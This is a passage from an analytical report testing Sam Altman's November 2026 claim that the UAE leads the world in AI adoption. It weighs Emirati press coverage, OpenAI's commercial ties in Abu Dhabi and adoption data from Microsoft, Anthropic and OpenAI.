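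Gulf News is privately owned. Three Emirati businessmen relaunched the paper in the 1980s, and one of them, Obaid Al Tayer, later became the UAE's minister of state for financial affairs. Gulf News covered the signing by publishing WAM's text. Neither that text nor Al Bayan's article mentions MGX or its investment in OpenAI, although the investment is relevant to the emirate's agreements with the company.

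Gulf News used official text for its report but chose how to present it. It wrote in the page title that the Crown Prince signed "landmark" agreements, but correctly reported in the headline and article that he watched others sign them. One of the related stories below the article is about the UAE ranking first in the world for AI adoption. Someone reading about the deals could therefore come away with much the same impression as Altman's stage remark would have given, without having read the remark.

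Reporters Without Borders placed the UAE 164th of 180 countries in its 2025 press freedom index. Freedom House, an American research organisation, rated the country "Not Free" in its 2025 report on political rights and civil liberties, with 18 points out of 100. Journalists in the UAE have good reason to be careful, because a 2021 law on cybercrime and rumours sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for publishing material online that mocks the state or damages its reputation.

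WAM's reports may still be accurate. The agency's English headline matches the quotation in the commentary, and its summary of Altman's other remarks agrees with Al Bayan's. State media are more likely to report a foreign guest's remarks accurately when the remarks are favorable and on video.

Under these restrictions, an Emirati editor who thought Singapore had a better claim would gain little by printing that and might lose a lot. The local press would probably not have challenged Altman's remark even if it was wrong, so the lack of criticism there is not evidence that he was right.

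### The National's interview and editorial

The National reported on an interview that its own editor-in-chief had conducted. Newspapers often do this at conferences, and it usually gets them access and good quotations. But an interviewer on the host's stage is in a weak position to press a guest, and it is awkward for the paper's reporter to point out a question that the editor did not ask.

The National's owner also had a connection to the news. Sheikh Mansour, who controls the paper's parent company, International Media Investments, became chairman of Mubadala in 2023. Mubadala became an OpenAI customer by signing one of the four agreements.

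Gnana's headline in The National was about human control of AI, and the summary line beneath it was about energy. The editors chose these over Altman's praise for their own country, which counts in favour of their news judgement. The paper has many readers abroad, and a warning about control from the head of OpenAI interests them more than his opinion of the UAE.

The emphasis on safety is weaker evidence of independence, because that message suited the hosts. Al Jaber had delivered it too, and the official account of the permits project stressed that officials would remain accountable for final decisions. Al Bayan, a government paper, also gave safety prominence, with a line under its headline about keeping the technology in the service of people. A headline about the Hugging Face break-in or MGX's stake in OpenAI would have been stronger evidence of independence, because it could have embarrassed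 a guest or an owner.

The National published an unsigned editorial, *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), at 7am the next day, 3 November. According to its summary line, the capital is "showing how advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another". The praise came when the agreements were less than a day old. One pilot, on food imports, was already in use, but ADNOC had yet to deploy OpenAI's platform.

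The editorial's headline and summary line refer to Abu Dhabi, not the whole country. This is more careful than Altman's claim, since the emirate's own institutions had signed the deals. Altman ranked the UAE above every other country, while the editorial presents Abu Dhabi as an example that others might learn from, which it could be without ranking first.

That evening, CNN Business Arabic, which International Media Investments runs in partnership with CNN, published an interview with a similar message. The interview was with the chief executive of Inception42, which will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data. Its headline was that the UAE's experience with AI offers lessons to other countries (نوفل, 2026, *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»*). The chief executive knows the projects well, but Inception42 earns money by carrying them out and would benefit if other governments wanted to copy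 them.

### Criticism and fact-checks

Nobody seems to have published a fact-check of Altman's claim in the days after the speech, probably because fact-checkers prefer statements with a number or a date, and Altman offered an opinion about which country was the most "forward-looking". They could still have tested part of it by checking whether the UAE had led in measured use of AI every year since ChatGPT's launch.

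Only the ACN commentary was sceptical of the remarks. According to IT Business Net's copy, technology executives on Gulf stages "normally praise the host's ambition and leave", and Altman took the compliment "further than protocol required". The commentary argues that his answer about energy deserves more attention than his praise, because he needs to buy energy. It is also sceptical of Al Jaber, who it says was advertising Abu Dhabi as a reliable supplier.

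This criticism of motive is fair, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, since a salesman can praise a customer accurately. The commentary doesn't compare the UAE with any other country or give figures on how many Emiratis use AI. It also may not have gone through an independent newsroom. Oddly, the most complete quotation and the only published doubt come from this same minor source.

About a dozen articles are enough to settle some questions about the coverage, because a single report can show what an outlet wrote. WAM's Arabic report dropped the word "adoption", and Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, wrote "among the most".

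Reuters, EconoTimes and The Next Web all left out the claim, but three articles are too few to show how widely it was reported. Even if half of all foreign reports had included it, three chosen at random would have a one-in-eight chance of all omitting it. These three were also not a random sample, since EconoTimes drew partly on Reuters and all three are in English. Much of the UAE's population comes from South Asia, and South Asian newspapers follow Emirati news closely. Coverage in Hindi, Urdu or Malayalam could have treated the claim differently.

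## Altman's earlier praise of the UAE and OpenAI's business there

Altman knows more than almost anyone about who uses AI, because his company makes ChatGPT. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the UAE when he praised it. The company was signing up customers in Abu Dhabi, an Abu Dhabi fund owned some of its shares, and OpenAI's first big data centre outside the United States was under construction nearby. Altman's record helps to show how far to trust his claim.

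### Compliments since 2023

Altman visited the UAE in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out, during a tour of many countries. In Abu Dhabi he said the emirate had been talking about AI "since before it was cool". He also met Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the UAE's finance minister, at a meeting the minister for AI attended. Dubai Media Office's *Maktoum bin Mohammed meets with CEO of company behind ChatGPT* reports that they discussed partnerships between OpenAI and the government. OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 that October.

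In February 2024, Altman told the World Governments Summit in Dubai by video link that the UAE could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox", a place where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before general rules are written. Newman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* that Altman thought it very hard to get regulation right "in a vacuum" and wanted somewhere contained where people could experiment and see what went wrong. He added that the UAE was well placed to be "a leader in the discussions" about global rules. He was praising the UAE as a place to test AI, which had little to do with how many Emiratis used it. A country willing to host such tests would also be convenient for OpenAI. Newman notes that Altman was courting Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture at the time.

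OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, its Abu Dhabi data-centre project, in May 2025, and Altman said the partners were turning "a bold vision into reality". On 26 September that year, Abu Dhabi's AI university gave Altman its first honorary doctorate. The next day he met the UAE's president, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, sat in on the meeting. Menon's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that Altman praised the country's AI vision and its international partnerships. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* has almost the same sentence and attributes it to WAM, so both articles probably relied on one official paraphrase.

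Altman made his most similar earlier remark on 14 October 2025, when he appeared by video with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, at the Dubai technology fair GITEX Global. He said the UAE's leadership on AI strategy had been "incredible to see". According to GITEX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman & G42 Group CEO Peng Xiao discuss future* (2025), he hoped it would show others "what it looks like for a forward-thinking country to really embrace AI". His ADIPEC remark a year later was stronger, with "the most forward-looking" in place of "a forward-thinking" and "in the world" added.

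| Date | Altman on the UAE | OpenAI's business there |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Abu Dhabi discussed AI "since before it was cool" | Talks with the government about partnerships |
| February 2024 | A possible "regulatory sandbox" | G42 partnership; search for investors in a chip venture |
| May 2025 | "A bold vision" | Stargate UAE announced |
| September 2025 | Praise for its AI vision, in paraphrase | Stargate UAE under construction; MGX already a shareholder |
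| October 2025 | "A forward-thinking country" | MGX buys more OpenAI shares |
| November 2026 | "The most forward-looking country in the world" | Four agreements; a funding round; talks on more computing capacity |

OpenAI had something to gain in the Emirates on each of these occasions. Although that looks bad, the same pattern would appear if Altman were sincere, because chief executives mostly travel to places where they have business. The best sign of his sincerity is the 2023 remark, which he made before the G42 partnership and before MGX existed. He admired the UAE then for its early commitment to AI, the same reason he gave in 2026.

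### Stargate UAE

Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. Stargate UAE is the first project abroad to use the name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it is also the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build their own AI capacity in coordination with the US government.

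G42 is building the site. Its chief AI officer, Andrew Jackson, said at GITEX that G42 would also own much of the physical infrastructure, while Oracle supplied cloud systems, Cisco the networking gear and OpenAI its platform and models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project* says OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster together, using Nvidia chips. OpenAI can therefore run a large data centre without owning most of it.

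The plan is for 1 gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at a cost of $30 billion. This is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The UAE is looking for other tenants for the rest of it.

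No part of Stargate UAE was reported to be running when Altman spoke, or five weeks later. On 8 December G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the capacity planned for the whole campus. The buildings were then entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. OpenAI had expected them to go live in 2026.

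Even a finished campus would be weak evidence of adoption in the UAE, because it is far too big for the country's own needs. Based on the International Energy Agency's total for 2025, the world's data centres draw an average of about 7 watts per person. At full power, the first two buildings would draw about 18 watts for each of the UAE's 11 million residents, the full gigawatt about 90 watts, and the 5-gigawatt campus about 450. Much of that computing would have to serve people elsewhere. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. It probably could, but his claim is about capacity rather than use, and Oracle is one of the suppliers.

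The war has also changed the plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites six people familiar with the project, four of whom said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase was expected to go ahead at its current site, near an air base that hosts American troops, with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

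OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" it shared with the UAE. If OpenAI believes it is helping to increase AI adoption there, Altman's praise for the country is partly praise for his own company's work.

#### The chips

The buildings need advanced chips, and the American government decides how many the UAE can have. Since 2023 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips there, partly because US officials feared the technology would reach China. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a rule that would have capped the number most countries could buy. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

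Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* went too far in concluding that the UAE was no longer subject to restrictions on high-power chips. The cap had gone, but the older licensing requirement remained. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Washington can therefore slow the project by holding back licences.

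In return for its access, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times. In February 2024, the day before Altman's "sandbox" remark, G42 had already announced that it would scale back in China. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the UAE would fund American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The deal gives OpenAI computing capacity in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for its American data centres.

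### MGX and the funding round

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in a round that valued the company at $157 billion. It was also one of the original backers of Stargate in the United States, and in October 2025 it and other investors bought shares from OpenAI's staff at a valuation of $500 billion. A dollar it invested in 2024 would be worth about $8 at the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, before allowing for dilution (the reduction in each shareholder's percentage when a company issues new shares).

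In early 2026 OpenAI could raise huge sums without relying on the Gulf. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, for a total of $110 billion. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money.

The autumn funding round went less smoothly. In September OpenAI set out to raise up to $30 billion, and Reuters reported that the deal could value it at over $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the valuation. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 22 October OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, and that investors from the UAE were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm. OpenAI wanted signatures by the end of the following week, which would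 have been 30 October, the last Friday before ADIPEC.

The deadline passed with the round unfilled. On 31 October, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the target had dropped by $10 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments. Altman spoke in Abu Dhabi two days later. On 6 November, a source said that OpenAI had closed on a first $11 billion at the lower valuation. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that investors had named MGX and SoftBank as participants.

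The round was still open at the beginning of December. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and was struggling to reach $20 billion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays the newspaper's account of "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders, and of a financial adviser who could not find one wealthy client interested in buying. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) gives the same target and valuation. The amount already raised is less certain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a CNBC headline on 12 November, but the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion in December. The higher figure may include promises as well as money received, and it reached the site through a post on X,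 so the Financial Times is the better guide.

Altman therefore praised the UAE during a difficult fundraising, when Emirati investors mattered more to OpenAI than they had in the spring. Computing capacity may have mattered even more than cash. Dina reports that OpenAI was also negotiating for more capacity from the UAE, and that it told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The whole $20 billion would cover about 3% of that.

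Altman's public praise was unlikely to persuade MGX to invest billions, since the fund could study OpenAI's accounts and was already an investor. But such praise takes little effort and helps maintain a good relationship.

### What he has told other countries

Altman's praise of the UAE is less informative because he has praised other countries in similar terms. On 2 April 2025 he posted on X that AI adoption in India was "amazing to watch" and that "india is outpacing the world". When OpenAI announced its first Indian office, on 22 August 2025, he said the country had "all the ingredients to become a global AI leader". On 1 October 2025, when OpenAI announced agreements with the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, he said that South Korea had "all the ingredients to be a global leader in AI".

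Altman was more restrained about Japan. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024, and he spoke of the country's "rich history of people and technology coming together to do more", a compliment that doesn't rank Japan against other countries.

Altman's ADIPEC claim is stronger than any of his earlier recorded praise of the UAE and most of his praise of other countries. He described India and South Korea as having the ingredients to become leaders, but said the UAE had been in front for years.

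The exception is his post about India, which also put one country ahead of the world in adoption. It fits poorly with the word "consistently" because he wrote it in the middle of the period when the UAE was supposedly leading. The two remarks can be reconciled, since Altman was writing about India during a craze for making pictures with ChatGPT, and "outpacing" suggests fast growth, while "forward-looking" suggests commitment. But several countries can come first if he picks whichever measure flatters the country he is talking about.

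Altman also tells governments that they have no choice but to use AI. At the start of September 2026 he spoke to representatives of the G20, the group of large economies, in a public conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He said countries could regulate AI differently, and could build data centres or rent them, but using the technology was "not negotiable. You have to use it." He compared refusing AI to refusing electricity a century ago, according to Prokerala's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). Two months later he held up the UAE as a country that had gone "all in". Altman believes every country must adopt AI and he also sells it, so he has reason both to admire a country that adopts it eagerly and to use that country as an example for other customers.

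### How much weight to give his word

A made-up calculation shows how much an interest like his can weaken testimony. Suppose that five countries have an equal claim to lead the world in adoption, so that each starts with a 20% chance. A neutral expert would name the UAE 90% of the time if it really led and 10% of the time if it did not. Hearing that expert name it should raise the chance to about 69%:

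(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A visiting supplier might also praise the UAE 90% of the time if it led, but 60% of the time if it did not, because he is on his host's stage and wants its business. Replacing 0.1 with 0.6 gives about a 27% chance that the UAE leads, only slightly above the starting point. The percentages are invented, but the comparison explains why it matters whether Altman praises other countries in similar terms. Each time he does, it becomes more likely that he would have praised the UAE whether or not it led.

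There are reasons to judge Altman's claim less harshly. OpenAI can see how many people in each country use ChatGPT, how often they return and how many pay, while outsiders see only what it publishes. Naming one country as the leader is also slightly riskier for OpenAI than saying that a country has all the ingredients, because it wants customers in Singapore, India and South Korea too. Altman may also be right about the order of events. Perhaps OpenAI went to the UAE because Emiratis were already keen users, and the contracts and investments followed.

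Stargate UAE is weak support for that last argument. G42 is building the campus and will own much of it, so OpenAI has put less of its own money at risk than the $30 billion price suggests. The campus is also too large for local demand to explain, and cheap energy, Emirati capital and the deal with Washington are better explanations. The four November agreements are more relevant because they involve Emirati organisations using OpenAI's products, although the emirate's government backs most of these customers.

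OpenAI's private data are the best reason to take Altman's claim seriously, but they cover only its own products. He could not use them to find out how many people in Singapore use Google's Gemini, or how many in China use a domestic chatbot. Because he quoted no figure at ADIPEC, his listeners could not tell whether he was summarising OpenAI's records or being gracious to his hosts. His remark therefore deserves only a little more weight than any other supplier's praise for a large customer.

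## Measured use of AI in the UAE and other countries

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI use their own records to publish figures on how much people in different countries use AI. Microsoft's figures support Altman's claim, putting the UAE first in every period from early 2025 to mid-2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures support it much less, and OpenAI's matter most here because Altman runs the company.

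### How Microsoft puts the UAE first

Microsoft published its latest estimates of AI use on 21 September 2026, six weeks before ADIPEC. They cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). An estimated 73.3% of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between April and June. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) lists Singapore second at 64.3%, followed by Ireland at 49.9%, France at 49.6% and Norway at 49.4%. The figure was 33% in the United States and 18.8% worldwide.

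Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures the share of working-age people, defined as those aged 15 to 64, who used a generative AI product during the period. It doesn't measure how much they used it. The figure includes use anywhere, at home or at work, so the headline of Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* was wrong to call it workplace usage.

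Microsoft can't count these people directly. It starts from the computers it can observe and scales up, using a formula that its researchers published as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first term comes from diagnostic data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. The data show visits to AI sites, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft's own Copilot. This is a big advantage over the other two companies' records, which cover only their own products. Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold covers everything the person does on the computer, not just time spent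 with AI.

For the second term, the researchers count active Windows devices in a country, scale the number up to include other operating systems, and divide by the working-age population. They then rescale the results so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Despite its name, the term is therefore a relative score for access to computers.

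The third term adds phones. Misra and colleagues take each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics firm, and assume that AI use has the same ratio. If D is the share of people who use AI on a computer and M the share who use it on a phone, the total is:

AI user share = D + M − (D × M)

The subtraction keeps people who use AI on both devices from being counted twice. It assumes that using AI on one device makes someone no more likely to use it on the other, which is probably false. The researchers acknowledge that this may make their totals slightly too high.

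The UAE's published 73.3% can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that AI use on phones and on computers is equally common there, so that D and M are the same. Each must then be about 48.3%:

0.483 + 0.483 − (0.483 × 0.483) ≈ 0.733

About 9 million of the UAE's 11 million residents are of working age, so 73.3% means roughly 6.6 million users. If Microsoft has overestimated phone use in the UAE and the true value of M is 31%, the total falls to 64.3%, the same as Singapore's. Only a large error in M, of more than a third, would eliminate the UAE's current lead in this way, and it would have to affect the UAE but not Singapore.

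### Was the lead consistent?

Microsoft has published comparable figures for four periods. The last two columns divide each country's rate by the world's.

| Period | UAE | Singapore | UAE's lead (points) | World | UAE ÷ world | Singapore ÷ world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 15.1% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 3.1 | 16.3% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
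| January–March 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 6.7 | 17.8% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 9.0 | 18.8% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The UAE was first each time, but its lead in the first half of 2025 was very small. On the same assumption about phones and computers, an error of less than 4% in the UAE's phone figure would have been enough to erase it. Misra and colleagues rounded both countries to 59% in their text and described them as leading together.

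The lead over Singapore has since grown to nine percentage points. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reported that the UAE was also pulling further ahead of the global average. That is true in percentage points, but the UAE's rate has stayed at 3.9 times the world's, so the two have grown at the same pace, while Singapore's has grown more slowly. Matching the world's pace is still impressive for a country that started near 60%, because it had fewer people left to adopt AI. The share of working-age UAE residents who did not use AI fell by about a third, from 40.6% to 26.7%.

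Microsoft credits the UAE's "sustained, long-term investment in digital infrastructure, skills, and governance" (quoted in Reddy, 2026, *UAE continues to top world in AI adoption with 70.1% usage rate*). This explanation may be right, and it is close to Altman's own, but records of website visits can't show why people made them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) appears to contradict the ranking, with the UAE at 54% and Singapore at 61%. The UAE figure is probably an error. The report's figures for Singapore and the United States match those Microsoft (2026) published for the second half of 2025, but Microsoft's figure for the UAE was 64.0%.

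The bigger problem with "consistently" is that Microsoft's data for this measure go back only to late 2024, so they cover roughly the second half of the four years Altman was talking about. The UAE may well have led in 2023 too, but these figures can't show it. The UAE's four first places also aren't four independent confirmations, because Microsoft used the same basic method each time. If that method overstates the UAE's position, it has probably done so in every edition.

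### Claude

Anthropic measures how much people in each country use Claude, its chatbot. Anthropic's *Geography* defines the index as a country's share of all Claude use, adjusted for its share of the world's working-age population:

Usage index = (country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of working-age population)

A score above 1 means that a country's share of Claude use is larger than its share of the population. A country with 0.2% of the people and 0.6% of the use scores 3.

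Microsoft's figures can be put in the same form. If a country's share of the world's AI users is divided by its share of the world's working-age people, the result is simply its own rate of use divided by the world's. For the UAE in the second quarter of 2026, that is:

73.3 ÷ 18.8 ≈ 3.9

Microsoft's index counts the people who use AI, while Anthropic's measures how much they use Claude. A programmer who works with Claude all day can therefore count for more in Anthropic's index than dozens of people who try it once.

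The UAE was outside the top five countries in Anthropic's September 2025 data, the first edition with country figures. Israel scored highest at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6, Australia and New Zealand at 4.1 each, and South Korea at 3.7, so the UAE scored no more than 3.7. India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

The next edition, Anthropic (2026), covered use in November 2025. According to *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026), on the personal blog muratesmer.pages.dev, Israel still led with 4.90, while Singapore had 4.19 and the United States 3.69. A blog is a weak source for exact values, but the order of these countries is consistent with the earlier edition.

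These rankings are a poor test of whether a whole population has taken up AI. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT and is especially popular with programmers, which helps to explain why Israel, with its large software industry, ranks so high. The UAE could have more AI users per head than Israel and still rank well below it. But Singapore, one of the UAE's closest rivals, is ahead of it on Anthropic's measure and behind it on Microsoft's, so Singapore may well use AI more intensively.

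### OpenAI's own figures

In January 2026, more than nine months before Altman's speech, OpenAI published a comparison of countries in *Ending the Capability Overhang*. It gives Singapore and the Netherlands as examples of small, rich countries that lead in the share of their population using ChatGPT. The UAE is not among the examples, though it would have been an obvious choice as a small, rich country and one of OpenAI's most important partners. Its absence doesn't prove that it was behind, because the two countries were only examples.

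The report also gives numbers of ChatGPT users for some partner countries, though it does not always specify whether they are weekly or monthly. Dividing them by approximate national populations allows a rough comparison with Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025:

| Country | ChatGPT users, from OpenAI | Share of all residents | Working-age AI users, from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
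| South Korea | More than 25 million, monthly | 48% | 30.7% |
| UAE | More than 3.5 million, period not given | 32% | 64.0% |
| United Kingdom | More than 20 million, period not given | 29% | 38.9% |
| Ireland | More than 1 million, weekly | 19% | 44.6% |
| Italy | More than 6 million, period not given | 10% | 27.8% |

South Korea, which came 18th in Microsoft's ranking, is well ahead of the UAE here. Counting only people of working age would widen the gap, because the UAE has unusually few children and pensioners.

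The difference might shrink if the Emirati figure is weekly, since more people use a product monthly than weekly. OpenAI may also have rounded down or used an old number for the UAE. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on Microsoft's figure for South Korea. Its 30.7% implies about 11 million AI users of working age, fewer than half the number OpenAI reported for ChatGPT alone. Duplicate accounts and users outside the age range could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. South Korea also did well in Anthropic's index. If Microsoft has missed that many people in South Korea, the UAE's lead over the country could be much smaller than in Microsoft's ranking, or might not exist.

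For the UAE, the two sources differ in the other direction. Microsoft's 64.0% implies about 5.8 million AI users, 2.3 million more than OpenAI's minimum for ChatGPT. The additional users may have used Gemini, Copilot or another product. The World Bank study that Gulf News reported in August also put the UAE in the top ten for ChatGPT adoption, but not first. On the available evidence, ChatGPT adoption in the UAE is high, but probably not the highest in the world.

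#### "Thinking capabilities"

OpenAI was mainly interested in how deeply people use ChatGPT. Its report introduced a measure it calls "thinking capabilities", which counts reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them. For each country, OpenAI calculated:

Thinking capabilities per person = (reasoning tokens used) ÷ (monthly active users)

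OpenAI included only people on the $20-a-month Plus plan, to compare users with the same access to its models. "Per person" therefore means per subscriber, not per resident, so a country where only a few enthusiasts pay for ChatGPT could score very highly.

*How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) is OpenAI's own summary of the findings, written by George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries. It covers the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. Average use in the leading countries was three times that in the countries at the bottom. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, so the UAE ranked fourth at best. The summary doesn't give the UAE's rank and mentions the country only as a partner in education. Vietnam and Pakistan also ranked high in the use of agents and other advanced tools, while Singapore sent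 the most coding messages per person.

The price of a subscription probably lowers the UAE's position. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people there may subscribe only if they expect to use ChatGPT a lot. A well-paid professional in Abu Dhabi or Dubai can easily afford a subscription for casual use, and casual subscribers lower the average even if the country has many heavy users. The measure also excludes people on the more expensive Pro plan and companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, which matters in a country where large state companies are important customers.

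Reasoning tokens are also a questionable measure of useful work. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, criticised OpenAI for equating them with productivity and for not mentioning that it would benefit from greater use. A simple question that saves somebody an hour may need very few tokens. OpenAI also found a sevenfold difference between a typical Plus user and a heavy user at the 95th percentile, more than twice the gap between leading and lagging countries. A country's average could therefore depend heavily on who subscribes there.

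This is weak evidence that the UAE uses AI less deeply than Pakistan, but it does not support the claim that the UAE leads.

### What could change the UAE's rank

The UAE differs from most countries in its population as well as its policies. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom moved there to work, and most of the population lives in a few modern cities. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft* notes that smaller populations tend to be more digitised. Comparing the UAE with the United States or France is a little like comparing a big city with a whole country. Anthropic found that people in Washington, DC, used Claude 3.8 times as much as expected from the city's population.

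The UAE's largely urban population, with its many foreign workers and young professionals, makes its lead over large countries less impressive as an achievement of government policy, but doesn't make the lead false. Population also can't easily explain why the UAE is ahead of Singapore, which is even more urban and also has many foreign workers. Microsoft measures AI use as a share of working-age people, which already removes much of the advantage of having few children and pensioners.

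The UAE's labourers could pose a bigger problem for Microsoft's estimate. Many foreign residents work in construction, cleaning or delivery, and are likely to own a phone but no computer. Microsoft observes mostly people at computers and assumes that phone users behave in a similar way. Suppose that 60% of working-age residents have a computer and 80% of those people use AI, but only 30% of everyone else does. The true share is:

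(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60

Many office workers have one computer at work and another at home. Because Microsoft counts devices, not owners, the country could still get the maximum score for access to computers. The calculation would then start from 80%, before adding any phone users. These numbers are invented, but counting devices this way could plausibly change the UAE's rank. Singapore has migrant labourers too, but they make up a smaller part of its workforce, so the method could inflate the UAE's figure more than Singapore's.

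Privacy settings may make some European countries look worse than they are. Windows users can refuse to send diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. When a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends its result with the global average:

Adjusted share = (w × country's own share) + ((1 − w) × global share)

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If 70% of a country's observed users use AI, the global share is 30% and the country's opt-in rate is half the average, Microsoft records 50%. The adjustment makes sense statistically, because a small sample is unreliable, but it lowers the figure for any country with unusually high use. A European country could therefore be closer to the UAE than Microsoft's figures show. But the UAE leads Ireland by more than 23 points, which is a large gap for this adjustment alone to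 explain.

The UAE's first place is only among the countries Microsoft could measure. Misra and colleagues gave separate estimates only to countries with at least 2 million people and enough traffic, and combined many of the others into regions. Iceland, Luxembourg and Estonia all have fewer than 2 million people, so they could not have ranked first. Estonia is a serious candidate on at least one count, because OpenAI has put a version of ChatGPT into all its secondary schools. Microsoft also has limited data from Russia, Iran and parts of China. The gap is large for China, where many people use domestic chatbots.

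VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country, probably lower the UAE's measured AI use more than they raise it. The UAE blocks many internet calling services, and some residents use VPNs to get around this. If they leave the VPN on while using AI, a company that locates people by internet address will count their use in another country. VPNs may raise Singapore's measured use, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China and people there may connect through nearby countries. Correcting for VPNs would therefore be more likely to raise the UAE relative to Singapore than to lower it.

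Microsoft also has a financial interest in the UAE through its stake in G42, which is a good reason to want an independent check of its ranking. But there is no sign that the company adjusted the ranking to please its partners. It published its method and ranked its home country, the United States, 21st in the first quarter of 2026. It has also acknowledged that "no single metric is perfect" and plans to add other indicators. Anyone can download its country estimates, but outside researchers would need the underlying Windows data to repeat the whole calculation.

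## Surveys and government rankings

Surveys can capture AI use that company records miss, such as chatbots on phones or Chinese products on which Microsoft has little data. In the largest recent survey to include the UAE, 97% of respondents there used AI, a far higher share than Microsoft estimated for about the same time. The UAE does less well in rankings of countries' readiness for AI, placing 19th in one of the best known and eighth in another.

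### What people in the UAE report

Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led the survey with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. They recruited participants through online panels, an average of about 1,000 per country.

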